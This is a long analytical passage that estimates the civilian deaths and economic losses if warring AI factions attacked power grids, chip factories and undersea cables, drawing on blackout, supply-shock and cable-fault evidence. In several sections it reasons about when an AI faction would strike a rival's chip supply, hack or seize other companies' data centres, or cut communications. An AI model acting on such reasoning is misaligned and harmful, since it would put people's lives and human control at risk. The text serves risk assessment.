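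Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, found stronger evidence of an increase in deaths. They trained three statistical models on deaths from 2010 to 2024, accounting for temperature, holidays and the Covid-19 pandemic. They tested the models on early 2025 and used the most accurate one to predict how many people would have died without the blackout. In Spain, 167 more people died over three days than the model predicted, with a 95 percent credible interval of 28 to 300. Portugal had no clear increase.

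Konstantinoudis and Riou put the Spanish increase at 2.4 percent, but 167 excess deaths is 4.8 percent of the number the monitoring system expected. The 2.4 percent figure is probably a mistake, since the two estimates of excess deaths are otherwise close. García-García and colleagues found the largest increase among people aged 65 to 84, while Konstantinoudis and Riou found it among women aged 85 and over.

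Over the whole week, excess deaths in Spain fell to 72 (interval −202 to 319). This may be because some very frail people died only a few days earlier than they otherwise would have, or because four more days of ordinary variation hid a real effect. Either way, the Spanish data are good evidence that a ten-hour blackout in mild weather kills at most a few hundred people in a country of almost 50 million.

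The percentage increase in deaths was about six times as large in New York as in Spain. New York's outage lasted longer and happened in August, and many residents lived in tall buildings. But the New York estimate depends on only two days of deaths, and Konstantinoudis and Riou warn that studies of this design have limited statistical power. They also cite research that found increases of only 2 to 6 percent after smaller New York outages between 2002 and 2014. The evidence from Tokyo is mixed. Konstantinoudis and Riou cite an increase of about 11 percent in the three days after a typhoon cut off power there in 2019, while *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage* reports little effect on mortality.

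The Spanish blackout lasted only ten hours, but registries could not send in their death records for several days afterwards. They later caught up, but in a war that kept the power off for months, governments might not know how many people were dying or where to send help.

### Several days: nursing homes and the Texas storm

Researchers can compare deaths among nursing home residents because the homes keep records and some lose power while others nearby do not. After Hurricane Irma struck Florida in 2017, residents of homes that lost power were about 25 percent more likely to die within seven days than residents of homes that did not. Over 30 days, the difference was about 10 percent. If residents normally die at a steady rate, the extra deaths equaled 1.75 days of ordinary deaths after the first week and 3 days after 30 days, so they continued after the first week, but more slowly. Homes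 that lost power may also have suffered more storm damage, so the power loss might not explain the whole difference.

In February 2021, a winter storm caused a deadlier power cut in Texas. About 4.5 million homes and businesses lost electricity, some for as long as four days, in temperatures well below freezing. The cold increased demand for electricity and gas for heating, while it froze gas wells and power station equipment. To prevent a total blackout, the grid operator ordered utilities to cut off as much as 20,000 megawatts of demand.

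Some of those cuts stopped pumps, compressors and processing plants that supplied gas to power stations. Many owners had not registered these facilities as critical customers, so the utilities did not know to spare them. With less gas, the power stations produced less electricity, which made it harder to reconnect anyone. Federal investigators attributed 44 percent of the unplanned generator failures to freezing and 31 percent to fuel problems, mostly a lack of gas. An attack on either the gas or the electricity supply could start the same cycle. A faction that aimed only at a rival's electricity might also cut off the gas that heats homes.

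The Texas health department attributed 246 deaths to the storm, about two thirds of them to exposure to cold. BuzzFeed News estimated that 702 more people than expected died in the worst week, with a range of 426 to 978. Most of the difference is probably deaths among people with heart disease, diabetes or other illnesses whose death certificates did not mention the storm. The estimate is less certain because it had to allow for Covid-19, which was still killing many Texans.

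Neither figure separates deaths caused by the blackout from deaths caused by the weather. Some people would have died in the cold even with electricity, and others died on icy roads. *Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents* comes closer to isolating the effect of the outages. Of 1,174 Texas nursing homes, 231 reported losing power or water. The study compared the change in mortality at these homes with the change at the others, and found that losing power or water was associated with a 0.13 percent higher mortality rate (95 percent confidence interval 0.03 to 0.23). This presumably means 13 additional deaths per 10,000 residents.

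Many Texans lost several services at once. *Community-scale big data reveals disparate impacts of the Texas winter storm* studies power cuts, burst pipes and access to food together in Harris County, which includes most of Houston. A family without heating might also have had no running water and no open grocery store nearby, so researchers cannot easily assign each death to a single cause.

### A model of Phoenix in a heat wave

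No large American city has lost all its power during an extreme heat wave. *How Blackouts during Heat Waves Amplify Mortality and Morbidity Risk* (Stone, Gronlund and colleagues, 2023) used computer models to estimate what would happen if Atlanta, Detroit or Phoenix did. For Phoenix they simulated a five-day heat wave from July 2006, when the temperature reached 45°C (113°F). The simulated city lost all power for 48 hours and recovered it gradually over the next 72.

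Stone and colleagues placed each member of an artificial population in a real type of building and calculated how hot the building would become. Published curves relate deaths to outdoor temperature, so they converted each person's indoor conditions into an equivalent outdoor temperature and used the curves to estimate how many people would die.

| City | Modeled heat deaths with power | Modeled heat deaths without power |
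|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 2 | 6 |
| Detroit | 107 | 221 |
| Phoenix | 19 | about 13,250 |

The study's text gives the increase in Phoenix as about 700 percent, but 13,250 deaths is about 700 times 19. The modeled deaths equal nearly 1 percent of the city's population. Phoenix is much hotter than the other two cities, and 99 percent of its homes have central air conditioning, so almost everyone would lose their usual protection in a blackout. In Detroit, where only about half of homes have it, many people would be exposed to the heat even with the power on.

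The conversion to outdoor temperatures is the weakest part of the estimate. While air conditioning works, a home in Phoenix stays at nearly the same temperature whatever the weather. The statistical relationship between indoor and outdoor temperature is therefore very flat, so the conversion turns a few degrees of indoor warming into an enormous rise in the equivalent outdoor temperature.

At typical American death rates, about 170 people in a city of 1.45 million would die in any five days. By a rough calculation, the blackout would have to make the risk of death nearly 80 times as high to add 13,250 deaths. Stone and colleagues list a 5.5 percent increase in risk for each additional degree Celsius in Phoenix. If everyone faced the same risk, that increase would require heat equivalent to weather about 80°C hotter than the point where the curve begins. No real weather could have provided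 data for that part of the curve.

Stone and colleagues compare their result with 130 heat deaths in 2021 among about 8,200 homeless people in the Phoenix area, a rate of 1.6 percent. They acknowledge that those deaths occurred over a whole warm season. The model predicts a rate more than half as high in only five days among people with homes, which seems too high. The model also assumes that everyone stays home, and leaves out evacuation and emergency cooling centers. But it predicts that more than half the population would need emergency care in a city with fewer than 3,000 emergency department beds, so some people might die for lack of treatment.

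Even a tenth of the modeled toll would be about 1,300 deaths in one city, nearly eight times the best estimate for all of Spain. The season of an attack could therefore affect the death toll as much as the target does.

### Months without power: Puerto Rico

Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico on September 20, 2017 and destroyed much of its grid. The average household went 84 days without electricity before the end of the year. *Hurricane María and Public Health in Puerto Rico* discusses three death tolls for the storm: 64, 2,975 and as many as 4,645.

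The lowest figure was the government's original count, which mostly included deaths that death certificates linked directly to the storm. The highest came from a Harvard survey by Kishore and colleagues, who visited 3,299 randomly chosen households, asked who had died, and applied the results to the whole island. Because the sample included only 38 deaths after the hurricane, the 95 percent confidence interval was wide, from 793 to 8,498.

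Santos-Burgoa and colleagues, at George Washington University, instead compared all registered deaths from September 2017 to February 2018 with a prediction from earlier years. They adjusted for the many people who had left the island, since a smaller population should have fewer deaths. Their estimate of 2,975 excess deaths, which the government adopted, has a much narrower interval, from 2,658 to 3,290. The two studies are compatible because 2,975 lies well within the survey's wide interval, even though the survey covered a shorter period and produced a higher number.

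A simpler comparison in *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria* gives a lower number. From mid-September 2017 to the end of March 2018, 18,510 people died, 1,650 more than in the same months a year earlier. This method ignores emigration, so it probably understates the effect. The paper is most useful for its data on causes of death. Deaths from heart disease, diabetes, sepsis, chronic lung disease and Alzheimer's disease all increased, and more than three quarters of those who died were 65 or older. People can live with most of these illnesses for years if they have medicine, clean water and regular care.

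The hurricane also blocked roads, damaged houses and cut off telephones, so the number of people who died from the loss of electricity alone remains unknown. But households in the Harvard survey attributed about a third of the deaths to delayed or interrupted medical care. Some of this was a direct result of the power cut, which left patients unable to use breathing machines at home and forced some clinics to close.

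### From New York to the whole country

The New York study can provide a rough estimate for a national blackout of the same length. About 8,400 people die in the United States on an average day. If a two-day blackout raised that number by 28 percent everywhere, then

excess deaths = 2 days × 8,400 deaths a day × 0.28 ≈ 4,700

Scaling New York's 90 deaths by population, from 8 million people to 340 million, gives a similar estimate of about 3,800. But applying the Spanish increase of 4.2 percent over three days gives only about 1,100. A national blackout of this length might therefore kill between about a thousand and several thousand people, and more in extreme weather.

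The same formula gives about 860,000 excess deaths for a year-long blackout, but almost no evidence supports that number. The 28 percent increase comes from two days in 2003, when New Yorkers still had food and medicine at home and hospitals still had fuel, so it can't show how much deaths would rise after those supplies ran out.

Some early dangers would also decline. People might learn not to run generators indoors, and patients who depend on electrical equipment would either get help or die in the first days. These changes would make the formula's result too high. Hunger and infection would make it too low, and their effect would probably be much larger after a few months without outside help.

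The estimates below show how poorly length alone predicts deaths.

| Event | Length of power cut | Excess deaths | Per million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, 2025 | About 10 hours | 167 | 4 |
| New York, 2003 | Parts of two days | 90 | 11 |
| Texas, 2021 | Up to four days | 702 | 24 |
| Phoenix heat wave (model) | Two to five days | 13,250 | 9,200 |
| Puerto Rico, 2017 | Weeks to months | 2,975 | 900 |

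Puerto Rico's excess deaths were about a fifth of its normal deaths, close to New York's increase. This similarity does not justify applying the New York percentage to outages lasting several months, because Puerto Ricans regained power gradually, received food and fuel from the mainland, and could fly there for treatment. People in a country with no working neighbors would have none of these advantages.

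The blackouts with the best mortality data were too short for most data centers to run out of diesel. By the time an attack on the grid had shut down much of a rival's compute, hospitals and waterworks might also be running out of fuel.

### Food after a worldwide collapse

Modern farms need electricity for irrigation, and they depend on factories that use it to make fertilizer, pesticides and fuel. In *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (2023), Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues modeled harvests of corn, rice, soybeans and wheat after a disaster that disabled electrical grids worldwide. These four crops provide 57 percent of the calories people eat.

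In the model's first year, farmers have enough fuel for their machinery, but electric irrigation pumps stop and only about a tenth of the usual fertilizer and pesticide is available. From the second year, the fuel, fertilizer and pesticide are gone, and farmers depend on animals and hand tools.

| Crop | Modeled fall in yield, first year | Modeled fall once stocks are gone |
|---|---|---|
| Corn | 30% | 48% |
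| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |

North America would lose about 30 percent of its yields in the first year and 48 percent later, while Africa would lose about 26 percent overall. Parts of central Europe could lose 75 percent. *Agricultural input shocks affect crop yields more in the high-yielding areas* also finds that the most productive regions lose most when farmers cannot get these inputs. A region with little industrial agriculture may still suffer if it normally imports food.

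Moersdorf and colleagues compared places that now use much fertilizer and machinery with places that use little, rather than observing farms that lost their supplies. They assumed that a farm deprived of these things would perform like one that never had them. The comparison produces at least one strange result, that rice yields would rise by more than 10 percent without pesticides. The model leaves out the supply of seeds and farmers' unfamiliarity with older methods, so Moersdorf and colleagues think the real losses would probably be larger.

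They do not estimate deaths, but their figures suggest when hunger might become widespread. World food reserves last four to seven months. If these four crops represent food as a whole, a fall of 15 to 37 percent in the first year equals about two to four and a half months of normal consumption, and reserves could cover most or all of it. In the second year, the shortage would be four to six months of consumption, with little left in reserve to cover it. People could gain more time by eating the corn and soybeans they now feed to animals.

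This calculation assumes that governments share food perfectly and that trucks, ships and trains can deliver it. In a real collapse, some cities would run out of food long before the world did. *Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled* notes that earlier writers assumed mass starvation in such scenarios because farming depends so heavily on industry. Moersdorf and colleagues' results make mass starvation less certain, provided food can still reach people.

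### The claim that 90 percent of Americans would die

By far the largest estimate of deaths from a long blackout comes from the debate about electromagnetic pulse (EMP), a burst of energy from a nuclear explosion high above the ground that can damage electronics over a wide area. In 2001 the US Congress established the EMP Commission to study the threat. Its chairman, William Graham, testified in July 2008, a few months after the date on the commission's report, *Critical National Infrastructures* (2008).

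The 90 percent figure came from a novel, according to the House Armed Services Committee transcript *Threat Posed by Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Attack* (2009). Representative Roscoe Bartlett said he had read an advance copy of *One Second After*, in which 90 percent of Americans are dead a year after an EMP attack, and asked whether this was realistic. Graham answered, "We think that is in the correct range." He added that nobody had experienced such a loss in a country of 300 million people, and that about 30 million could probably survive as a basically rural economy.

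Later speakers repeated the number with more confidence. Pry (2015) told Congress in *The EMP Threat* that an EMP attack or a severe solar storm could kill up to nine in ten Americans through starvation, disease and the collapse of society. Two months later James Woolsey, a former CIA director, gave a Senate committee estimates of two thirds and 90 percent, according to Power Magazine. He attributed them to the commission's 2008 report. Lowell Wood, another member of the commission, described its estimate less precisely, as "tens of millions, perhaps a great deal more", quoted in The National Interest's *Millions of Americans Could Die*.

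At the hearing, Graham explained his estimate by comparing the country with its past. The United States had about 31 million people in 1860, most of them in the countryside. But the land could have fed more people than lived there at the time. Wood compared life after an EMP attack with the 1880s, when the country had at least 50 million people. By Graham's reasoning, using the 1880s would mean that about 17 percent of a population of 300 million survived, instead of 10 percent.

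The loss of farm production would not by itself kill nine tenths of Americans, because the remaining harvest could feed far more than a tenth of them. In the model by Moersdorf and colleagues, North American yields fall by about half after all industrial supplies are gone. Earlier research they cite predicted a 60 percent fall.

The 90 percent claim is more plausible if almost no food can reach the cities. Graham agreed at the hearing that an average city has about a three-day supply of food. He also accepted Bartlett's description of a country where the pulse had disabled most people's cars and left them to travel on foot. Under those conditions, most city residents might starve or flee while grain remained on distant farms.

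If factions in a war over compute attacked power stations and transformers without using an EMP, trucks could still run for as long as they had fuel. Moersdorf and colleagues estimate that the world's above-ground fuel stocks are almost three times what agriculture uses in a year. People would have to get the fuel out of storage tanks without grid power, and might fight over it, but that would be much easier than replacing millions of vehicles.

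The claim also assumes that the blackout stays almost complete for a year. Richard Garwin, a physicist who wrote the first paper on the pulse from nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, disputed that this was inevitable. In 2015 testimony to the U.S. Senate (*Senate Hearing 114-483*), he recommended switching off threatened transmission lines within seconds, running the grid as separate islands and installing devices that block damaging currents. He said these steps would largely prevent lasting damage to the high-voltage network. They would not stop an attacker that used explosives. But if operators could restore even a few hours of power a day with undamaged equipment, waterworks could fill their tanks and fuel depots could load their trucks.

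## Accidents and shortages: chip factories and their supply lines

The loss of a chip factory harms people much more slowly than a power cut, which can kill within hours. The phones, cars and medical devices people already have keep working. Existing AI data centers also keep working, so an AI faction would attack a chip factory mainly to stop a rival from growing. The best evidence on the effects of such an attack comes from accidents, trade disputes and shortages of materials, which have stopped or threatened chip production several times since 2021.

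### Two kinds of chip factory

Chip factories build circuits on thin discs of silicon called wafers. Leading-edge and mature-node factories use different machines and serve mostly different customers.

| | Leading-edge chips | Mature-node chips |
|---|---|---|
| Main locations | Taiwan, with smaller output in South Korea and the United States | China, Taiwan, Japan, Europe, the United States and Southeast Asia |
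| Equipment | Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes | Older machines from several makers, some of them second-hand |
| Main customers | Makers of AI accelerators, phones, laptops and servers | Makers of cars, medical devices, telephone networks and power equipment |
| Time to replace lost output | Years, since few companies can make these chips at all | Months if another factory can make the chip, years if someone has to build one |

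A mature-node chip may cost only a few cents, but before a carmaker can switch to a similar one from another supplier, it has to test the replacement, often for months, because a faulty chip could disable the brakes.

### How an AI accelerator reaches a data center

One company in Taiwan, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), makes almost all advanced AI chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by the research organization Epoch AI. Designers such as Nvidia send TSMC their plans, and it builds the processors on wafers. Three other companies make high-bandwidth memory by stacking memory chips. TSMC then joins the processor and memory on a single base, which is called advanced packaging. Assemblers mount the result on a circuit board and build the boards into servers, as IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* explains. Finished accelerators usually travel by air because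 they are so valuable for their weight.

In its supply chain models, Epoch AI assumes that a chip uses wafer capacity about 12 weeks before its sale, and memory and packaging capacity about 8 weeks before. Installation then takes a few weeks to three months. If TSMC stopped making wafers tomorrow, data centers could therefore keep receiving new machines for three to six months.

Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers used more than 90 percent of the world's supply of high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, but only about 12 percent of leading-edge wafer production. Most leading-edge wafers became phone processors and other products. A halt in advanced packaging would therefore affect almost only AI, while a halt in wafer production would take far more wafers from other industries than from AI.

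### What a rival keeps when its supply stops

Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 accelerators that would have the same peak speed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running. The total had tripled in a year, so about 13 million were sold in 2025. Sales have since grown about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that rate, the world would make about 33 million in 2026 and own about 53 million by the end of the year. This projection relies on Epoch AI's estimates of past sales, which could be wrong by half in either direction.

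Suppose all production then stopped. The compute left after some number of years would be

compute left = starting stock × (1 − share that fails each year)^years

Public data on failure rates is poor, but Epoch AI estimates that an Nvidia AI chip typically lasts three to six years. That suggests a yearly loss of between a sixth and a third of chips.

| Years after production stops | Millions left if a sixth fail each year | Millions left if a third fail each year |
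|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53 | 53 |
| 1 | 44 | 35 |
| 2 | 37 | 24 |
| 4 | 26 | 10 |

The table probably exaggerates the early losses. More than half of the chips would be less than a year old. Owners also now retire many chips because newer ones are cheaper to run, and they would no longer have that reason. A shortage of spare parts, however, would increase the losses.

Stopping production still hurts a rival badly. If output had continued to grow 2.5-fold, the world would have had 120 to 130 million H100-equivalents a year later, instead of 35 to 44 million. But the effect comes too late to matter in a war that lasts weeks.

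A rival could also grow without any new chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that five leading AI developers were using about 6.1 million H100-equivalents of compute at the end of 2025, well under half of what was running worldwide. OpenAI had the largest share, about 1.7 million. A faction that started with that share could in principle grow about ninefold by renting, buying or hacking existing machines. Destroying the factories would make those machines more valuable, giving both factions more reason to seize or destroy the data centers of companies not involved in the war.

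Both factions would probably depend on the same factories, since one company makes nearly all the chips. This is a reason for restraint, as with a shared power grid, but a weaker one for a faction that is ahead and growing more slowly. Suppose faction A starts with 3 units of compute and doubles its total each year, while faction B starts with 1 unit and quadruples its total. After two years, B is ahead by 16 units to 12. If A destroys the factories at the start, it stays about three times as large as B. This is Fearon's problem of shifting power again, except that the declining side can preserve its lead without attacking its rival directly.

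### Short stoppages with long effects

Since 2021, five well-documented events have interrupted chip production or its supplies.

| Event | What stopped | How long | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas storm, February 2021 | Power to three companies' factories | Days without power, one to four months to recover | Samsung lost or damaged 71,000 wafers |
| Renesas fire, March 2021 | One production line in Japan | 29 days closed, 97 days to full output | About 63 days of lost output |
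| Invasion of Ukraine, 2022 | About half of the world's chip-grade neon | Months or longer | Very high prices, few lost chips |
| Nexperia dispute, autumn 2025 | Exports of finished chips from China | About five weeks | Some car factories closed |
| Closure of the Strait of Hormuz, from March 2026 | About 30 percent of the world's helium | Months | High prices, rationing for some buyers |

During the storm that cut power across Texas, the city utility in Austin told its largest customers to shut down so that it could supply homes and hospitals. Samsung, NXP and Infineon all had chip factories there. The outage lasted days, but restarting a chip factory takes longer because engineers have to clean and recalibrate the machines, and many half-finished wafers are useless. Samsung took until the end of March to return to normal and put its losses at 300 to 400 billion won, roughly $300 million.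 NXP lost about a month of production, and Infineon expected to need until June to recover. A strike on a regional grid could therefore set back chip production for months, even if operators restored power within a week.

The fire at the Japanese company Renesas began on March 19, 2021, in a machine that plates wafers with metal. It burned 11 machines, about 2 percent of those in the building, according to Renesas' *Notice Regarding the Semiconductor Manufacturing Factory (Naka Factory) Fire (Summary of Updates)* (2021). Nobody was hurt and the building survived, but the fire also damaged the air conditioning and the supply of purified water, and the whole production line stopped.

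Production restarted on April 17 and returned to its earlier level on June 24, according to Renesas' *UPDATE 10* (2021). If output rose steadily between those dates, the line lost the equivalent of 63 days of production. Shipments did not recover until about the third week of July. The fire cost the company about 23.9 billion yen (some $220 million) in operating profit, according to Evertiq's *Renesas tally up the costs of the Naka factory fire* (2021).

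Even this recovery needed outside help from as many as 1,600 people a day, who came from equipment makers, material suppliers and construction companies, according to Renesas' *UPDATE 5* (2021). In a war that damaged several factories at once, they would all need the same specialists, some of whom would be unable to travel.

Other factories could have made about two thirds of the products from the burned line, but they were already busy. Carmakers had cut their chip orders early in the Covid-19 pandemic, and electronics companies had taken the capacity. When car sales recovered, chips ran short. Argus Media reported that about two thirds of the Renesas line served the car industry, so the fire worsened the shortage. In September 2021, the consultancy AlixPartners estimated that the shortage would cost carmakers 7.7 million vehicles and $210 billion in revenue that year. The factory accidents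 caused only part of these losses, but the total shows how much production can depend on a few cheap parts.

The Nexperia dispute caused similar harm without any physical damage. Nexperia is a Chinese-owned company in the Netherlands that makes simple, inexpensive chips. It makes many of its chips in Europe but sends most of those to China for packaging. On September 30, 2025, the Dutch government took control of major decisions at the company because it feared that production would leave Europe. Four days later, China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants. Few carmakers had large stocks of the chips because they hadn't expected such ordinary parts to run out. Honda had to stop its car factory in Celaya, Mexico, for about three weeks and cut production in the United States and Canada. China began to allow exemptions in early November.

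### Neon and helium

Chipmakers use neon in the lasers that print circuits on many kinds of chip. Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, two companies in Mariupol and Odesa purified about half of the world's chip-grade neon. Both stopped work in early 2022, and neon prices rose severalfold. Yet chip production largely continued. Manufacturers had built up stocks and found other suppliers after a price rise in 2014, and neon producers in China and South Korea increased their output.

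The helium shortage of 2026 was another such test. Chip factories use helium to cool wafers and to find leaks in vacuum chambers, and nothing else works as well for many of these tasks. Qatar produced about 63 million of the world's 190 million cubic meters in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat*. Qatar separates helium from natural gas at Ras Laffan, a plant that Iran attacked at the start of the war. Production there had stopped by March 2, and ships could not leave through the Strait of Hormuz. Small (2026) reported in *A Helium Shortage Is About to Hit the Chip Industry* that about 200 of the special containers that carry helium were stranded.

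The chip industry was badly exposed. Taiwan bought nearly 88 percent of its imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46 percent four years earlier (Hsiao 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). South Korea relied on Qatar for nearly 65 percent of its helium (Jacobs, *Drone strikes halt a third of the world's helium supply*). Helium prices rose by 40 to 100 percent or more. The American supplier Airgas told one customer to expect no more than half of its normal monthly amount (Hindustan Times, *Iran War Chokes Off Helium Supply Critical for AI*).

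Some reports in March expected chip factories to run short of helium within weeks. TSMC predicted no significant effect in the short term, and the memory maker SK hynix said it had enough in stock. The companies seem to have been closer to the truth. By July the United States had become the leading source of helium for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). AI chip production also kept growing despite the loss of nearly a third of the world's helium supply, though it might have grown faster with more helium. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the chips Broadcom shipped for Google doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

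The lasting damage in Qatar is much smaller than the first shock. Repairs could take up to five years, but the broken equipment accounts for only about 14 percent of Qatar's helium exports, or less than 5 percent of world production. Most of the shortage came from the closed strait and the halted plant, so it could ease once ships sailed again. A war that kept several sea routes closed for years would be harder to adapt to, and governments might make the shortages worse by keeping supplies at home. China temporarily banned helium exports on July 10 (Hsiao, 2026, *China's temporary helium export ban*).

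The cases of neon and helium suggest that an attacker can't easily stop leading-edge chip production by cutting off one material. The factories need small amounts, can pay almost any price, and usually keep stocks. Small expects chipmakers to outbid all other buyers of helium, including hospitals, which need it to cool the magnets in MRI scanners. An attack on the helium supply might therefore leave hospitals short before it affected the chip factories it was aimed at. Similarly, during a drought in 2021, Taiwan's government stopped irrigating a large area of farmland so that homes and factories, including chip factories, would have enough water.

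### Harm to patients

The clearest case of a chip shortage harming patients involves breathing machines. In June 2021 the Dutch company Philips recalled millions of them, most of which treated sleep apnea, a condition in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. Its main competitor, ResMed, could not get enough chips to fill all its orders, and many patients waited months for a machine. ResMed began selling a version without the chip that sends data to doctors over the telephone network, which let it make more machines but made remote care harder.

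The recall created that demand, so the chip shortage explains only part of the delay. There seems to be no estimate of how many people became sicker or died while they waited. American ambulance services had trouble replacing old vehicles in the same period because manufacturers couldn't get enough truck chassis, partly for lack of chips. Nobody seems to have counted deaths from this either. The evidence supports the claim that many people were treated late, but not that there was mass death.

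Medical device makers buy a very small share of the world's chips, so chipmakers have little commercial reason to serve them first. But a government that wanted to protect patients could reserve enough chips for them without taking many from other buyers. Hospitals can also repair old equipment or share it for a while, though the danger would grow over several years as machines wore out.

Losing mature-node chips would do the most harm if the power grid were damaged at the same time. A large transformer is mainly steel, copper and oil, but the relays that protect it and the systems that control a substation need mature-node chips. Telephone exchanges, water pumps and repair crews' trucks need them too. In 2021 and 2022, a component shortage kept the American company Itron from delivering all the electricity meters that utilities had ordered. This was an inconvenience on a working grid, but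 after an attack on the grid, a similar shortage of relays could lengthen blackouts and so raise the death toll.

Losing leading-edge chips would harm people less directly. The immediate harm would be economic, as manufacturers closed and their workers lost their pay. New phones, laptops and servers would become scarce and expensive, and people would keep old ones longer. Over a few years, companies that run hospitals' records or process payments would have trouble replacing worn-out servers.

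### Estimates for a war over Taiwan

Economists have studied this kind of loss mainly by imagining a war between China and the United States over Taiwan. Their estimates differ because they include different things.

| Estimate | Scenario | Loss | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Economics, January 2024 | War involving the United States | About $10 trillion, or 10 percent of world output, in the first year | Lost chips, blocked trade, sanctions and a financial shock |
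| Bloomberg Economics, January 2024 | Blockade without a war | About 5 percent of world output in the first year | The same causes, in milder form |
| Rhodium Group, December 2022 | Blockade | More than $2 trillion of economic activity at risk each year | Lost trade and chips, before sanctions or any military response |

Rhodium Group, a research company, attributed up to $1.6 trillion of its total to firms that could not make their products without Taiwanese chips. Revenue at risk differs from lost output because it counts the value of parts as well as the value each firm adds, and because some firms would find other chips. For comparison, world output fell by about 3 percent in 2020, the first year of the pandemic.

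The larger estimates are a poor guide to what an AI faction's attack on chip factories alone would cost. Much of the $10 trillion comes from governments cutting off trade with each other, which might not happen if no government was responsible for the attack. But both studies assume that the rest of the world's factories, cables and power grids still work, so an AI war that also damaged those could cost far more.

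A fall in income can kill people even where no bomb lands. In a study of 59 developing countries, Baird, Friedman and Schady (2011) found that when income per person fell by 1 percent, infant mortality rose by 0.24 to 0.40 deaths per thousand births. About 120 million children are born in developing countries each year. If income there fell by 10 percent, then

additional infant deaths = 120 million births × 2.4 to 4 per thousand ≈ 290,000 to 480,000

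This is only an illustration. It assumes that poor countries would lose as much as the world average, although the losses Bloomberg projects fall most heavily on Taiwan and its main trading partners. It also applies a relationship from ordinary recessions to a much larger one. But it suggests that the economic damage from a chip war could kill more people than the shortage of chips for medical devices.

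### Whether an attacker could spare mature-node chips

An attacker that wanted to stop a rival's growth would not need to deprive people of cars or ventilators. Damage can be confined to one building, as in the Renesas fire, when the factory's older production line kept running in another building on the same site. It can also be confined to one company. In August 2018, a computer virus stopped several TSMC factories for up to three days but did not affect other chipmakers. An attack confined to buildings or software that served only AI could in theory leave most civilian supply intact. Memory and packaging for AI accelerators are the most distinct parts of the chain, since Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* finds that AI uses almost all of both.

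The separation is less complete than those shares suggest. The companies that make high-bandwidth memory also make ordinary memory for phones, computers and cars, and after an attack they would shift production between the two to serve whoever paid most. AI servers also contain mature-node chips, mostly to manage power, so a faction might have a reason to attack older factories. Attackers would have less control over who suffered the more they relied on disrupting shared supplies. In Austin, the same emergency stopped Samsung's factory, which made chips for phones and computers, and the NXP and Infineon factories, which made chips for cars. Taiwan's leading-edge and mature-node factories also share a power grid, reservoirs and ports with its 23 million people.

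Whether mature-node supply survived would therefore depend mostly on how the attacker fought. A faction with precise weapons or good access to a factory's computers could confine the damage to advanced chips for a time. A faction that could only cut off power, fuel or shipping to the island would stop production of both advanced and mature-node chips, and would black out homes and hospitals long before its rival ran short of working accelerators.

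## Incident records: undersea cables and satellite communications

An AI faction could also cut its rival's communications, which would isolate the rival's data centers without destroying any compute. Undersea cables break several times a week for ordinary reasons, so there is much more evidence about cable failures than about attacks on chip factories or data centers.

### How traffic crosses the oceans

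Undersea cables carry over 99 percent of the data that travels between continents, according to the *Report of the Working Groups* (2026) from the ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies. Satellites matter most where no cable reaches, such as on ships, in remote villages and on battlefields.

Satellites could not replace the lost capacity if many undersea cables failed. 2Africa, a cable around Africa, has a design capacity of up to 180 terabits per second. Each Starlink internet satellite that SpaceX has launched since 2023 can send roughly 100 gigabits per second to the ground, so matching that one cable would take about 1,800 of them. Satellite internet also depends on cables, because most of its traffic passes through ground stations that connect to the fiber network.

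Undersea cables have about 150 to 200 faults a year, according to the International Cable Protection Committee's *Media Enquiries & Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). The committee, whose members include most of the industry, attributes 70 to 80 percent of faults to accidents, mainly involving fishing gear and ships' anchors. Earthquakes, undersea landslides, wear and faulty equipment cause most of the rest. The total length of cable worldwide grew from 1 million kilometers in 2014 to 1.7 million in 2025 while the number of faults stayed level, so faults per kilometer fell by about 40 percent.

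Most users never notice a fault because network equipment detects the broken path and sends the data another way. This works only if the other routes have room. Suppose a country has n cables of equal size, and each normally uses a share u of its capacity. The country can lose k cables without a shortage if

k ≤ n × (1 − u)

A place served by ten half-full cables can lose five and still carry all its traffic, and a place with two half-full cables can lose one. If a place has only one cable, no other cable can take over when it fails, however little traffic it carries.

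Real networks are less flexible than the formula assumes. Mauldin (2026) points out in *Navigating Hostile Waters* that the effect of a break depends on how many cables each telephone or internet company uses and whether it also has capacity on land routes. A company that has bought capacity on only one cable may go offline while its competitors stay connected. Congo Telecom had backup links when a West African cable failed on October 29, 2026, and reported no interruption for its customers, according to the Nigerian Tribune's *WACS Submarine Cable repairs enter critical phase*. The repair ship was due 13 days after the fault.

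### Few ships and long waits

Only about 22 ships repair the world's undersea cables, according to Nikolich and Gallo's *Who Repairs the Internet in Wartime?* (2026). A crew first needs permits and the right spare cable. The ship then sails to the fault, lifts the cable, removes the damaged part, joins in a new piece and lowers the cable back to the seabed. Each joint takes a day or more of calm weather, and the ship has to stay still throughout.

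Based on the ITU's figures for each stage, a typical repair takes one to three weeks from when the crew begins to prepare the ship, and distance can add to this. Africa has only one permanent, dedicated cable repair ship, which takes more than ten days to sail from Cape Town to a fault in the north of the continent.

The wait before a cable repair begins is often longer than the repair. The average wait rose from less than 20 days in 2012 to more than 50 in 2024, though the numbers of ships and repairs stayed about the same. The ITU blames slow permits, conflicting national rules and queues for ships.

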